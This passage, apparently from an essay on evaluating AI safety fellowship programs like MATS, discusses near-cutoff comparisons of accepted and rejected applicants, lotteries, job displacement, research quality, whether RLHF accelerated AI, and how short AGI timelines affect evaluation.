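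The choice of cutoff also matters. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that a numerical score decided which applicants, about 600 of them, went on to the final stage in 2026. But most of those 600 didn't get an offer. If scoring above the cutoff raised someone's chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, and the program raised a participant's chance of a career in the field by 20 points, people just above the cutoff would enter the field only 2 points more often than those just below. The cutoff in the mentors' final rankings is a better one to use, because the next person on the list gets no offer.

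None of the 17 programs in the audit has published such a comparison, but a few organizations doing similar work have tried.

- **Future Academy**, a six-month program on high-impact careers, surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, as had 71% of the rejected applicants. Without the comparison, the program could have claimed the whole 92%. But only 14 of the 30 replied, and with so few people the 71% is compatible with anything from about 42% to 92%.
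- **Leaf**, which works with teenagers, compared accepted and narrowly rejected applicants three months after a residential program in 2023. In Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, its director calls the results disappointing. Leaf stopped prioritizing residential programs and put its effort into cheaper online ones.
- **Animal Advocacy Careers** ran two randomized trials for people who wanted to help animals. It invited 161 of 321 applicants to an online course and 68 of 134 to a career advice call, and told the rest it had no place for them. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports better results on several measures of career change after six months. But more people in the control groups stopped answering surveys, and when outside researchers reanalyzed the data, none of the differences were statistically significant.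 A check of people's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey, also looked favorable, but it came within about a year of applying.

These studies show that small organizations can run this kind of test, and Leaf changed its plans because of one. The studies don't establish whether AI safety programs work.

When a commenter suggested a lottery at MATS, Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that a slightly worse intake could waste the time of people the field can't replace. A smaller lottery would meet most of this objection. A mentor who can't decide between two applicants could flip a coin, and nobody would have to work with someone they didn't want. If half of the roughly 100 mentors did this, each intake would provide about 50 pairs.

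Kidd has argued in a separate comment that many rejected applicants are capable people who can't find anything better. If so, the comparison should make MATS look good.

Someone who works for ML4Good raised the harder problem that a program may exist mainly for its three best participants, and a comparison near the cutoff shows nothing about them. Future Academy's organizers similarly thought that about four of their 21 fellows accounted for most of its impact. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. None of them offered data on this. A study near the cutoff can help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the program should exist.

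### Who would have had the job otherwise

Even a perfect lottery can overstate how much a program grows the field if jobs are scarce. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers compete for the same 100 jobs, and the winners get 60 of them. The trial shows that winners were 20 percentage points more likely to get a job than losers. But employers would have filled all 100 jobs without the program, so the field hasn't grown.

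To find out, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they chose. She found only one organization that does something close to this, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases of an employer hiring someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Long vacancies and repeated advertisements would also suggest a real shortage.

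Displacement matters less if the program's main benefit is speed or screening. Kidd says that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible. An employer benefits from hiring an equally good person three months sooner, or from not having to read 300 applications. Programs that make this case should report months saved instead of the share of alumni with jobs.

### Whether more people means better research

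An evaluator can find out how many people a program brought into AI safety without learning whether they did anything useful. MATS reports more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations in its recruitment notice, but a paper can be widely cited without making any AI system safer. Programs also have a strong incentive to report results that funders can count.

AI safety may need experienced people more than newcomers. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026 and thinks the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If she is right, another hundred junior researchers could take up time that mentors would have spent on their own work. But Bergal thinks many staff at leading safety organizations would do more good by founding or helping to run programs like these. Some of the junior researchers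 will also become senior mentors, if they have enough time.

Part of this is still testable. Kidd mentions having a panel of experts assess fellows' research at the end of the program. If the panel also read work by applicants who narrowly missed out, without knowing who had been a fellow, it could tell whether the program improved people's research. The panel still couldn't judge whether good papers reduce the chance of a catastrophe, for much the same reason that ten years without one would be little evidence about the effect of SB 53.

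### Whether the field has sped up AI

Some critics think AI safety work has made things worse. Their main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. They argue that it turned erratic text generators into products people would pay for, which brought in money and started a race between AI companies. They also worry that safety programs supply these companies with skilled staff and a good reputation.

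Defenders reply that companies wanted products that follow instructions and would soon have found this method or a similar one. They add that models trained without it are harder to control, and that researchers have to work with capable models to learn how such models fail. On this view, a company that can't hire a safety-minded engineer will fill the job with someone who doesn't care about safety.

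Career data don't help much in judging whether these programs do more good than harm. In MATS's 2024 survey, 56 of 72 respondents were doing alignment research and one reported working on AI capabilities. Even if one capabilities researcher did as much harm as 20 alignment researchers did good, the good would far outweigh the harm. But alumni who went to build more powerful models may have been less willing to answer. The categories also overlap. MATS later listed three alumni in capabilities work, and one of them described the job as both alignment and *pretraining*, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. More importantly, the critics' complaint is about the 56 alignment researchers. If ordinary alignment research makes AI more profitable, as critics argue, an evaluator can't count each of them as a success without first assuming that their work does more good than harm.

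Safety researchers almost certainly contributed to ChatGPT. Process tracing could help establish whether it would have arrived a month or three years later without them, because an evaluator could look for evidence that other teams were already close to the same method. But whether a delay would have made the world safer depends on what people would have done with the extra time, which documents cannot show. Bergal accepts that this kind of work can do harm but expects it to be very positive when thoughtful, well-informed people do it. A funder can reasonably act on that expectation while recognizing that it is a judgment rather than a finding.

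### When there may be little time

In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that the field probably has only a few years before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If he is right, the slowest programs will produce results too late. For example, a sixteen-year-old who takes a course now will finish university around 2031.

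One common argument for this work, which Bergal calls the *multiplier effect*, is that someone who recruits an equally talented friend adds a whole career to the field. Suppose a recruiter spends a year bringing in one person, who had a 10% chance of not joining otherwise. Over a 40-year career, that adds four years of work on average for the one year spent. If human researchers matter for only three more years, it adds less than four months. But the shorter period strengthens Kidd's argument about speed, because starting a year sooner adds a fortieth to a long career, but a third of all the work someone will do if only three years are left.

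Short forecasts also limit what evaluators can learn in time. Thomas-Walters would check people's jobs eighteen months after the admission decision, so a lottery held in early 2027 would produce results in the second half of 2028. Kidd thinks that is too long to wait, and a funder who shares his forecasts should probably agree. But an evaluator who has the scores of people who applied to these programs in 2023 and 2024 could look up the jobs they have since taken in a few weeks, without delaying any fellows.
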